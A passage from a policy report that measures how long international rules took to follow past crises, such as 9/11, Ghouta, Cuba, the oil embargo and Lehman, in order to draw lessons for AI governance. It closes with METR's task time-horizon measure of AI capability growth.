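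The Council acted quickly, but 174 of the 189 UN members had no vote on the resolution. The text does not define terrorism, so each government could largely decide whom the new crimes covered. The Global Observatory also reports sustained criticism of the Council for omitting human rights safeguards and an end date. A longer negotiation might have fixed these faults, but it might also have stalled over how to define terrorism.

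### Standards from a club of 31 members

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) responded to the same attacks in seven weeks. Governments had created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and in 2001 it had 31 members: 29 governments, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. In October, G7 finance ministers welcomed its decision to hold a special session on widening its mandate. FATF met in Washington on 29 and 30 October and agreed on eight recommendations against terrorist financing.

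The recommendations were more practical than resolution 1373. For example, banks would have to attach the sender's name, address and account number to a wire transfer and keep that information with the payment along the whole chain. Countries would have to license or register informal money-transfer businesses and prevent anyone from using a charity as a cover. FATF could move quickly because its existing methods suited the new task. McDonell (2012) explains in *Tackling terrorism financing* that terrorists and other criminals generally move money in the same ways.

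FATF's recommendations do not create legal duties, so under the counting rule FATF's response does not end the lag. The IMF's *The Sources of International Norms and Standards* separates the recommendations from formal sources of obligation such as resolution 1373 and the 1999 convention. FATF's members did, however, commit to assessing their own compliance by the end of 2001 and complying fully by June 2002. FATF (2002) announced on 1 February, less than five months after the attacks, that the first phase of the self-assessment was complete.

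FATF could also apply some pressure. International Information Programs' *FATF Cracks Down on Terrorist Financing* (2001) reports that from June 2002 FATF would start identifying places with inadequate controls and discuss possible counter-measures against them. Such measures can make it harder for a country's banks to do business abroad. FATF invited non-members to assess themselves on the same terms as members, although non-members had not helped set those terms.

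### Syria's chemical weapons

Rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives death tolls from 1,144 to 1,466. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to a Russian proposal to give up its chemical weapons.

The United States and Russia settled the terms in Geneva on 14 September, 24 days after the attack. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, the same day. The convention would not formally bind Syria until 14 October, according to the United Nations (2013), but Syria asked to apply it earlier. The two countries then took their plan to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention. The convention already let the OPCW's Executive Council decide how a state that joined late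 should destroy its stocks.

The Geneva text, published as OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), set a demanding timetable. Syria would list its weapons within a week. By November, inspectors would complete their first visits to declared sites and Syria would destroy its production equipment. Everything else would be eliminated by mid-2014. Inspectors would have an immediate right to visit any site, declared or not.

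The 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council approved an accelerated programme on 27 September. On the same day, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which required Syria to comply with the programme. Inspections began on 1 October, 41 days after the attack.

The United States and Russia disagreed about how the resolution could be enforced. US Secretary of State John Kerry stressed that it placed binding obligations on Syria. Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that it did not fall under Chapter VII and allowed no coercive measures, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013). Both positions were compatible with the text, which rested on Article 25 of the Charter. That article obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, but punishing Syria would require another resolution. Russia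 could veto that resolution, and in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria.

The declared weapons left Syria quickly, and the last of the chemicals were shipped out in June 2014. But Syria had not declared everything. After President Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new government gave inspectors much better access. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved. *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy* (Guldogan, 2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions in the spring of 2026. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first munitions destroyed under its checks since 2014.

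The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia still disputes the OPCW's findings about the former government. The deal was probably still worth making because it removed a large arsenal from a country at war. But it is a poor guide to how fast other states would accept intrusive inspections, because Syria was weak and facing an attack. The Council could not have imposed similar terms on one of its permanent members.

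Even other members of the Security Council had little part in the drafting. Guatemala's foreign minister said he would have preferred a greater role but accepted the need for urgency. This quick action also followed a 17-month deadlock, during which the Council adopted no resolutions on Syria and the war continued.

### The hotline and the test ban

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to send, decode and translate. On 20 June 1963, eight months later, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". The agreement took effect the same day, and the link opened on 30 August.

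The hotline is the closest precedent for the US–China channel on AI incidents. It cost little, needed only two signatures and no vote in the US Senate, and did not require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors. The agreement required the two governments to maintain a link but could not ensure that they used it well.

Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, less than ten months after the missile crisis began. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Only those three states had to ratify it for it to take effect. The US Senate gave its consent in September, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October, just under a year after the crisis began.

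The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks in July, but states had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. The lag would be about five years if measured from 1958. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had also been growing for years before the crisis.

The three governments reached agreement by leaving out underground tests and banning only those that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The United States had wanted inspections on Soviet territory to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, but the two sides could not agree on how many to allow. After the treaty, both superpowers carried out more tests than before, almost all of them underground.

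France and China, which were developing their own arsenals, refused to join and continued testing in the atmosphere. Negotiators tried to prevent such holdouts in a later treaty banning all nuclear tests, which states adopted in 1996. To ensure that it covered the states that mattered, they required 44 named states to ratify it before it could enter into force. Any one of these states can therefore block the treaty, and they include, as Szasz points out, firm opponents such as India. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force.

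### The oil importers' agency

Arab oil producers cut production and imposed an embargo on the United States and some other countries in October 1973. Importing countries competed for the remaining oil, which pushed prices up further. In February 1974 the United States brought the main importers together in Washington to plan a joint response. On 18 November 1974, 13 months after the embargo began, sixteen states signed an agreement creating the International Energy Agency (IEA).

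Members had to hold emergency oil stocks, at first equal to 60 days of imports, and have plans ready to reduce demand. If supplies fell by at least 7%, they would share the remaining oil under a fixed formula. They agreed on the threshold and formula in advance so that they would not have to negotiate them during the next shortage.

The agreement applied provisionally from the day it was signed, as far as each member's laws allowed. This spared the agency a 14-month wait, because the agreement did not formally enter into force until January 1976, 2 years 3 months after the embargo. The governments also founded the agency within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which already had staff and a building in Paris.

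A small group of importers could agree because they all wanted protection from the same risk. Oil producers and most poorer importers had no part in the decision. France stayed out until 1992, partly to avoid appearing to confront the Arab states. Full membership is open only to OECD countries, so the rules on oil stocks do not bind China or India, which have since become two of the largest importers.

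The IEA was slow to use its emergency powers. When the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies in 1979, members did not activate the sharing formula. They first coordinated a release of emergency stocks in January 1991, at the start of the Gulf War, more than 17 years after the embargo.

### After Lehman: a fast announcement and slow rules

The US investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, at the height of a financial crisis that had begun the year before. Six and a half months later, on 2 April 2009, leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, announced the Financial Stability Board, which would monitor risks across the financial system and coordinate national regulators.

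The new board replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which had existed since 1999. The board had a wider membership and a stronger mandate, but it could not bind any state.

Changing the rules for banks took longer. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, published the Basel III rules on 16 December 2010, 2 years 3 months after Lehman failed. Banks would have to fund themselves with more money from shareholders, which can absorb losses without making a bank default. The rules raised the minimum from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, and added a buffer of 2.5%.

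Basel III has no legal force until each country writes it into its own rules. The committee set a start date of January 2013 and gave banks until January 2019 to meet the full requirements, so that they would not cut lending during a weak recovery. The European Union and the United States both missed the start date and began applying the rules in 2014, more than five years after Lehman's failure. Those dates somewhat overstate the delay, because investors pressed many large banks to meet the final capital levels early.

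The committee finished the package only in December 2017. The last part limits how far a bank can use its own models to lower its estimated risks, and therefore the capital it must hold. Countries were to apply it from January 2022, but the committee postponed the start by a year during COVID-19. Under the committee's timetable, the main limit on models was still being phased in during 2026 and would take full effect in January 2028, more than 19 years after Lehman failed.

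Several of the largest financial centres are behind even that timetable. The European Union began applying most of the final package in January 2025 but postponed the rules on trading risks. Britain delayed its start until January 2027. US regulators published a proposal in July 2023, met strong opposition from banks and had not adopted final rules by the end of 2025.

| Shock | Response | Who decided | Lag to adoption | Lag to force |
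|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline | 2 states | 8 months | 8 months (first use: 10 months) |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 3 states | Almost 10 months | Almost 1 year |
| Oil embargo, October 1973 | International Energy Agency | 16 states | 1 year 1 month | 2 years 3 months (provisionally, 1 year 1 month) |
| 11 September 2001 | Resolution 1373 | 15 Security Council members | 17 days | 17 days |
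| 11 September 2001 | FATF recommendations | 31 members | 7 weeks | Not binding |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Financial Stability Board | G20 leaders | 6½ months | Not binding |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Basel III, first package | Authorities from 27 jurisdictions | 2 years 3 months | Not binding on states |
| Ghouta, August 2013 | Resolution 2118 | US and Russia, then the OPCW and Security Council | 37 days | 37 days (first use: 41 days) |

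*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the think tank Chatham House, treats the financial response as largely successful. It argues that the major economies all suffered at once, understood how the crisis was spreading and could work through existing institutions. This explains the emergency measures and the April 2009 announcement well. It explains less about Basel III, because those advantages did not prevent long delays once governments had to impose costs on their own banks.

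The reforms did include one rule that can tighten without a new agreement. Regulators score the largest banks on their importance to the global financial system, and Chatham House notes that a bank whose score passes a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and a higher capital requirement. Poorer countries had little influence over these rules, although the crisis had damaged their economies too. Many of their regulators later adopted parts of Basel III even though they had no seat on the committee that wrote it.

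## What separates fast responses from slow ones and from none?

In 26 cases where states took on a new duty or an international body used a power after a crisis, the lag ran from 17 days to almost 21 years, with a median of a little over three years. Adding crises that have not yet produced a binding rule raises the median to 4 years 3 months. States usually moved fastest when they could adapt an existing text and did not have to ratify the result. Opposition from a major power has blocked several other responses.

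### The cases side by side

The table orders the cases by lag to entry into force or, where a body acted under powers it already had, by lag to first use. The last two columns record whether a competent international organization existed when the shock came and whether drafters had a text or programme close enough to adapt. Both columns involve some judgement.

| Shock | Instrument | To adoption | To force | To first use | Body | Draft or model |
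|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 | Resolution 1373 | 17 days | 17 days | – | Yes | Yes |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Resolution 2118 | 37 days | 37 days | 41 days | Yes | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Notification convention | 5 months | 6 months | – | Yes | Yes |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline | 8 months | 8 months | 10 months | No | Partly |
| 11 September 2001 | Aviation security standards | 3 months | 10 months | – | Yes | No |
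| Chernobyl, 1986 | Assistance convention | 5 months | 10 months | – | Yes | Yes |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 10 months | 1 year | – | No | Yes |
| 11 September 2001 | Aviation security audits | 9 months | Not needed | 1 year 2 months | Yes | Yes |
| Iraq, 1991 | Special inspections | 7 months | Not needed | 1 year 7 months | Yes | Yes |
| Oil embargo, 1973 | International Energy Agency | 1 year 1 month | 2 years 3 months | 17 years | Partly | Partly |
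| Prestige, 2002 | Second tanker phase-out | 1 year | 2 years 5 months | – | Yes | Yes |
| Erika, 1999 | First tanker phase-out | 1 year 4 months | 2 years 9 months | – | Yes | Yes |
| 11 September 2001 | Ship and port security code | 1 year 3 months | 2 years 10 months | – | Yes | No |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 2 years 4 months | 3 years 7 months | – | Yes | Yes |
| SARS, 2003 | Health regulations | 2 years 2 months | 4 years 3 months | 6 years 1 month | Yes | Yes |
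| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Double-hull rules | 3 years | 4 years 3 months | – | Yes | Partly |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Amended health regulations | 4 years 4 months | 5 years 8 months | – | Yes | No |
| Iraq, 1991 | Model Additional Protocol | 5 years 10 months | 6 years 5 months | – | Yes | No |
| Argo Merchant, 1976 | 1978 Protocol to MARPOL | 1 year 2 months | 6 years 10 months | – | Yes | Yes |
| Lockerbie, 1988 | Plastic explosives convention | 2 years 2 months | 9 years 6 months | – | Yes | No |
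| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years 2 months | 10 years 6 months | 13 years | Yes | No |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | IAEA Statute | 11 years 3 months | Almost 12 years | – | No | No |
| Korean airliner, 1983 | Article 3 *bis* | 8 months | 15 years 1 month | – | Yes | No |
| Torrey Canyon, 1967 | MARPOL | 6 years 7 months | 16 years 6 months | – | Yes | Partly |
| 11 September 2001 | Beijing Convention | 9 years | 16 years 10 months | – | Yes | Partly |
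| Titanic, 1912 | Ship safety convention | 1 year 9 months | 20 years 9 months | 1 year 10 months | No | No |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | 5 years 4 months | Over 6 years 9 months | – | Yes | No |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | – | Over 7 years 1 month | – | Yes | No |
| Fukushima, 2011 | None binding | – | Over 15 years 8 months | – | Yes | No |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Basel III (not binding on states) | – | Over 18 years 2 months | – | Yes | Partly |
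| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | None binding | – | Over 47 years 7 months | – | No | No |

The last five rows are unresolved cases. The lag for Three Mile Island ends at Chernobyl, because it was Chernobyl that prompted the duty to report nuclear accidents. Listing Lehman's failure as unresolved is strict, since many countries have applied Basel III even though no treaty requires it.

Agreement usually came much sooner than entry into force. Governments or international bodies adopted 27 of the measures listed, including the Pandemic Agreement, at a median of 1 year 3 months after the shock.

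These medians come from chosen cases and would probably differ in a random sample of crises. Nobody has a complete list of crises to sample from, and reforms leave far more documents than crises after which governments did nothing. The rows are also not independent, because five of them follow from the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### How unresolved cases change the typical lag

Suppose three crises led to new rules after one, two and six years, and two others have produced none after eight and twenty years. The median lag for the finished cases alone is two years, but for all five (1, 2, 6, more than 8, more than 20) it is six. The unfinished cases can't change this median, because both have already passed six years. An average would be less useful, since it depends on how long those cases take.

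If a sixth crisis happened three years ago and has not yet led to a rule, its lag could turn out to be four years or forty. The Kaplan–Meier method handles this by counting each case only for as long as it has been observed. After one year, five of the six crises remain without a rule, and after two years four of them do, or 67%. The sixth crisis leaves the count at three years because it has not been observed for longer. Of the three still under observation at year six, one gets its rule, so the estimated share without one falls to two thirds of 67%, or 44%. This is the first time the share is below half, so the estimated median is again six years. The method assumes that after year three the sixth crisis is as likely to get a rule as the others that still lacked one.

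The median lag across all 31 rows of the full table is 4 years 3 months. The five unresolved cases have already lasted longer than that, so the median will stay the same however long they take. Counting each shock only once, by its fastest binding response, gives a median of just under five years.

The result still depends on which failures are included. Adding two more crises that led to no major new binding rule, the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, would raise the median of the rows to 5 years 8 months.

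### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The longest unresolved case is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons since 1975. Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the treaty has no independent inspection body. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

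In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a weapons plant but had no right to inspect it, and Moscow admitted the military cause only in 1992. Counting from that admission would be reasonable and would still give a lag of more than 34 years.

States did respond, but slowly. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, though the exchange was not legally required. In 1994 they set up a group to negotiate a binding protocol, and by the spring of 2001 its chairman had produced a complete draft that provided for declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft that July, arguing that inspectors would not catch determined cheats and that visits would expose defence work and commercial secrets.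 The argument had some merit, because a small laboratory can make a biological weapon with equipment that also has legitimate uses, while a reactor or a missile silo is much harder to hide.

The anthrax attacks that followed are a useful test of the idea that a crisis breaks deadlocks. Letters containing anthrax, sent in September and October 2001, killed five people in the United States, the country that had blocked the draft. The draft was finished and still available. Yet at the review conference that December, the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate altogether, and the meeting broke up without agreement.

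States are again discussing verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that a working group met in August 2026 for the second-to-last time before a review conference in 2027. Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven subjects, and it had five negotiating days left for its final report. The paper describes measurable progress mainly on a mechanism for reviewing scientific developments, while states remained far apart on controls over transfers of biological materials. Even a successful report would only recommend measures, so a binding inspection power is probably still years away.

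### Autonomous weapons: no single shock

Since 2014, states have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that governments extend by adding protocols on particular weapons. A five-day review conference that ended on 21 November 2026 extended the talks by two years.

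Under the new mandate, government experts will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

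In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries then proposed starting talks on a rulebook at the conference. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal. Mother Jones (2026) names the United States, Israel and Russia among the opponents of quick binding rules.

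The table has no row for these talks because there is no agreed shock to count from. The weapons have spread gradually. In the war in Ukraine, for example, Mother Jones reports that many drones have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack. Each step resembles the one before it, and governments have had no single day on which the old rules visibly failed.

A binding protocol adopted in 2028 would take effect six months after the twentieth state consented to it. Its supporters could easily supply twenty states, but the main producers of the weapons could stay out. Some states took a similar path on landmines in the 1990s, leaving the consensus forum and agreeing a ban elsewhere. The Option Space puts that negotiation at 14 months. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine treaty.

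### Testing the explanations

Having a competent organization already in place does not guarantee a fast response, or any response. One existed, at least in part, in 22 of the 26 finished cases, with lags from 17 days to almost 17 years, and in four of the five unresolved cases. An existing organization may be nearly necessary for a fast response when many states must agree, because the two large treaties negotiated without one took almost 21 years (ship safety) and almost 12 years (the IAEA). The two quick agreements reached without one, the hotline and the test ban, needed only two and three governments, respectively.

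States acted much faster when they had a draft or model to work from. The twelve finished cases with one had a median lag of about 1 year 4 months, compared with 9 years 6 months for the nine without. Some of that gap must come from the way the cases were rated, since anyone judging whether a text was "ready" already knows how quickly states accepted it. Drafts also tend to exist where governments have settled most of their differences. And a draft can still go unadopted for years, as the biological weapons protocol has.

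**Measures that did not need ratification generally took effect faster.** Twelve such measures relied instead on Council decisions, tacit acceptance, opt-out rules, an executive agreement or existing powers. They took a median of two years, and none took longer than 5 years 8 months. The fourteen that needed states to ratify or otherwise consent one by one took a median of about eight years.

Part of this gap also comes from the subject matter. States took a median of almost two years to adopt the fourteen texts that needed ratification or separate consent, against about eleven months for the others, which suggests that governments used treaties for harder questions. ICAO's audits and the Beijing Convention are a closer comparison because they followed the same shock and came from the same organization, but they also required very different things of governments. State-by-state consent can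 also be quick if only a few states need to give it, as with the notification convention after Chernobyl.

Governments apparently need to agree on what went wrong, such as an unmarked explosive or an undeclared stockpile, more than on who was to blame. Everyone knew within days that a Soviet fighter had shot down the Korean airliner, but the resulting rule took fifteen years. After Lockerbie, states adopted the explosives convention in March 1991, eight months before prosecutors charged anyone with the bombing. In 2013 Russia and the United States disagreed about who had fired the sarin at Ghouta but still voted for the same resolution. Agreement on blame may matter more when the remedy is to punish someone.

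**Harm across borders.** Chernobyl fits the explanation that states respond faster when harm crosses borders. So do Three Mile Island and Fukushima, which did most of their damage within one country and led to no new treaty. But COVID-19 harmed every country and produced slow, partial reforms. The attacks of 11 September took place in one country, using domestic flights, and led to the fastest binding response in the table. The missile crisis did almost no physical damage outside Cuba. Governments seem to have reacted to the fear that they could be next, and a foreign disaster can cause that fear even if no harm crosses a border.

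**Disagreement among the great powers** explains more of the failures than any other factor. Conflict between Washington and Moscow, or opposition from one of them, stopped the Baruch Plan and the biological weapons protocol, and has so far prevented binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two governments did agree on the hotline, the test ban and the Chernobyl conventions. Both of the Security Council's quick decisions also required great-power agreement, because any permanent member could have vetoed them.

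Alignment among powers is the hardest explanation to test fairly, because observers often infer it from the agreement itself. It also explains little about timing. The Soviet Union and the United States both accepted the text of Article 3 *bis* in 1984, but the United States has still not ratified it.

### What the ozone protocol shows about preparation

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and break down the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply each spring. States adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989, 3 years 7 months after the British report.

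The Option Space treats the case as a success for preparation. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) already provided a forum, industry had begun to support regulation, and officials such as US Secretary of State George Shultz pushed for a strong treaty. The dates support this reading more strongly than the paper suggests. In March 1985, two months before the discovery of the ozone hole was published, governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer and asked UNEP to arrange talks on a CFC protocol, to be adopted in 1987 if possible. States therefore adopted the protocol in the year they had chosen before they knew about the hole.

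The discovery may still have strengthened the text or kept the talks from failing. But the negotiators did not have firm evidence of what had caused the hole. A major research expedition produced results implicating CFCs, but they came out about two weeks after the protocol's adoption.

The chemical company DuPont was still developing substitutes for CFCs when it came out in favour of international limits in 1986, although The Option Space writes that it had already developed profitable alternatives. DuPont had researched substitutes in the 1970s, but it cut back the work around 1980 and resumed it only in 1986. Many of the substitutes still needed years of testing in 1987, but the company knew that it could probably make them, and regulation would create a market for them. A solution that looks feasible and profitable may therefore be enough for states to act quickly.

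The Montreal Protocol on ozone could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. It met this condition in 15 months, while a similar condition had held up MARPOL for almost ten years. The United States and the European Community, whose consent mattered most, both wanted the treaty. Parties also had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

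Governments began modestly, agreeing to freeze CFC use and then halve it over about a decade. They also let parties tighten the limits on chemicals already listed quickly, by a vote that bound everyone and needed no new ratifications. In June 1990 the parties voted to require a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, and the change took effect nine months later. Adding new chemicals still required a ratified amendment, which took just over two years. Today every country belongs to the treaty, and the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990, according to The Option Space.

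The protocol first became binding fourteen and a half years after the 1974 warning, so preparation did not make the whole process quick. Much of the work came before the shock, as it did with the health regulations and the aviation audits. For an institution that has not yet done that work, the lag will probably be longer than those in the table.

### Theories of why change comes when it does

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that officials recognize, solutions that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as public mood or a new government. Major change becomes possible during the short periods when the three meet, which he called policy windows. Someone, whom he called a policy entrepreneur, must then connect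 a solution to the problem before the window closes.

Kingdon built his theory of policy streams from interviews in Washington about US health and transport policy in the 1970s. It fits the ozone protocol and the health regulations after SARS, where a remedy already existed when the problem became urgent. It generally fits international treaties less well, because nearly two hundred governments each have their own politics. The theory is also hard to refute, because when a crisis produces no reform, one can nearly always find a missing stream afterwards.

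Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that is harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. In the 1990s, he used records of congressional hearings to measure attention to US earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Disasters changed what Congress discussed, but how much came of this depended on organized groups with something to propose. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for buildings that were safer in earthquakes, but hurricanes had no comparable community, so debate after hurricanes dealt more with relief.

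More discussion in a legislature falls far short of a binding international duty. Birkland's findings help explain why an event like Three Mile Island could dominate the news without producing a treaty, but they include no estimate of a lag.

Crises are only one way of getting governments to act together, according to Manulak's *Institutional Suboptimality in World Politics*, the introduction to a book on international reform. To negotiate, a government has to study the options, settle arguments between its ministries and win over its legislature, and this effort is wasted if other governments are not doing the same. Each government therefore waits until it expects the others to make the effort too. A shock solves this problem by giving them all the same moment to start. An anniversary or a major conference can also do this, and Manulak calls such dates "temporal focal points".

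Manulak's evidence comes mainly from environmental treaties. More than a third of the UN's global environmental treaties date from two two-year periods, around the 1972 Stockholm conference and the 1992 Rio summit. Governments timed Rio to mark Stockholm's twentieth anniversary, not in response to a sudden disaster. Manulak acknowledges that no comprehensive list of institutional changes exists, and he offers examples from other fields only as illustrations. Conferences also attract treaties that were nearly finished anyway, so some of the clustering may reflect the timing of signatures more than the reasons governments agreed.

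Several of the fast cases involved scheduled meetings, such as the ICAO Assembly after the 2001 attacks and the IAEA General Conference after Chernobyl. A fixed date can get governments to negotiate, but it doesn't give an opponent a reason to drop its objection. Deadlines have also failed, as the first one for the pandemic annex did. The review conference on autonomous weapons produced only a mandate for more talks, which is especially hard to square with the theory because a fixed date should help when change is gradual.

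In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon explained why opponents hold out. States first have to agree on terms and then keep to them. The longer they expect to deal with one another, the easier it is to keep an agreement in place, because a state that cheats has more to lose from future retaliation. But reaching the agreement becomes harder, because a state that wins slightly better terms by holding out will benefit from them for longer.

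If a state values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit today, terms that bring it an extra $1 million a year indefinitely are worth $10 million to it now. If it values next year's benefit at 50%, they are worth $2 million. The more patient state therefore has a reason to accept a much costlier delay for those terms. Each side may then wait for the other to give in.

Fearon's model fits the dispute over sharing pathogens and vaccines, where permanent terms would divide something valuable, and the hotline, which was quick partly because there was almost nothing to divide. Fearon gives some historical illustrations but does not measure delays across many negotiations. The model implies that agreements that are easy to revise should be easier to reach, since a loss today need not last. The ozone protocol is consistent with that, although easy revision can also make a cautious government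 fear what it will have to accept later.

Heidi Hardt's *Time to React* (2014) measures how quickly regional organizations agree to peace operations and deploy them. Hardt attributes much of the variation to informal relations among the ambassadors who make the decisions, and less to formal rules or resources. Ambassadors who already know and trust one another can settle a problem before the official meeting. This may help explain a three-minute vote in the Security Council. But sending a mission is a single decision under existing authority, so her results apply better to an organization's first use of its powers than to negotiating new ones.

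None of these theories explains much of the time between adoption and entry into force, which was most of the lag for treaties such as Article 3 *bis*. By then the opportunity created by the crisis has usually passed, the ambassadors have moved on to other work, and ratification is left to legislatures with other business.

### Two studies of crises as a route to AI rules

A March 2026 Chatham House paper by Wilkinson and colleagues draws lessons for AI by comparing the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, using desk research and expert interviews. It finds that four things shape the outcome: how leaders frame the event, who has legitimate authority, whether procedures for acting together already exist, and whether the main actors' incentives line up. It predicts the best results when a crisis hits all the major powers about equally, in a field where people trust the technical experts.

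In May 2017 the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to release them. The attack cost Britain's health service £92 million. Many organizations had not installed a fix that Microsoft issued two months earlier. Private companies and a new British cyber centre shared information informally, and an independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by buying a web domain. Britain then reorganized its crisis response, but Wilkinson and colleagues found "minimal international governance", because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. They credit the attack with clarifying that hospitals are off limits to cyberattacks, although they date the UN norms on the subject to 2015 in their notes.

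The condition of equal harm does not fit the longer record. Among the fast cases, the 2001 attacks, the Ghouta attack and the Erika spill all hit one country much harder than the rest. COVID-19 came closer to hitting every major power, and the response was slow. The financial crisis is the only example in the paper that meets all its conditions, and it led to non-binding standards. The paper is explicitly not a comprehensive audit of crises, and its three cases were chosen for variety. It also focuses more on whether governance changed than on how long the change took.

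The Option Space reaches similar conclusions from nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and epidemics. Its five conditions are an existing institution, clear attribution, harm across borders, political alignment and an available solution. It chose well-documented cases that are often cited in debates about AI and that had different outcomes, which makes its sample more balanced than a list of successes. But with five conditions and a handful of cases, several explanations fit equally well. Chernobyl had all five conditions, so it cannot show which ones mattered. The newsletter calls the result a rough map and says that the conditions overlap.

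It also gets some timings wrong by confusing adoption with entry into force. It says the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties entered into force in 1969, twenty years after work began, but states only adopted it that year. It took effect in 1980, so the lag was 31 years.

Both studies recommend preparing before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest drafting modular treaties that governments can adopt quickly when a crisis comes. Their example is a later amendment to the Montreal Protocol that covers gases that had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The United States led work on a full draft years before states adopted a version in 2016. The draft probably saved time at the end, but it went unused until the governments that opposed it changed their minds.

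## How quickly do forecasters expect AI capabilities and harms to grow?

The length of task that the strongest AI models can complete is the best-known measure of AI capabilities, and it has recently doubled about every four months. In several forecasts, AI takes over software engineering or AI research between 2028 and 2030, while one expert panel's median forecast for human-level AI is 2050. Harm has no comparable growth rate, because it also depends on who can use a model, what they want and how well others defend themselves.

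### Measuring a model by the length of a task

The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR has a suite of more than 200 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt many of them and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks, usually six times per task.

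A model's success rate generally falls as tasks get longer, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve to that decline. The curve can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives a success rate of 80%.

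The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can run by itself. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human completion times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee would probably need less time.

METR calculates a doubling time by plotting the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. Steady doubling makes a straight line on this scale, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. For example, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 113 days.

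METR (2026) published new estimates in January after enlarging its task suite. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives a later METR figure of 4.2 months.

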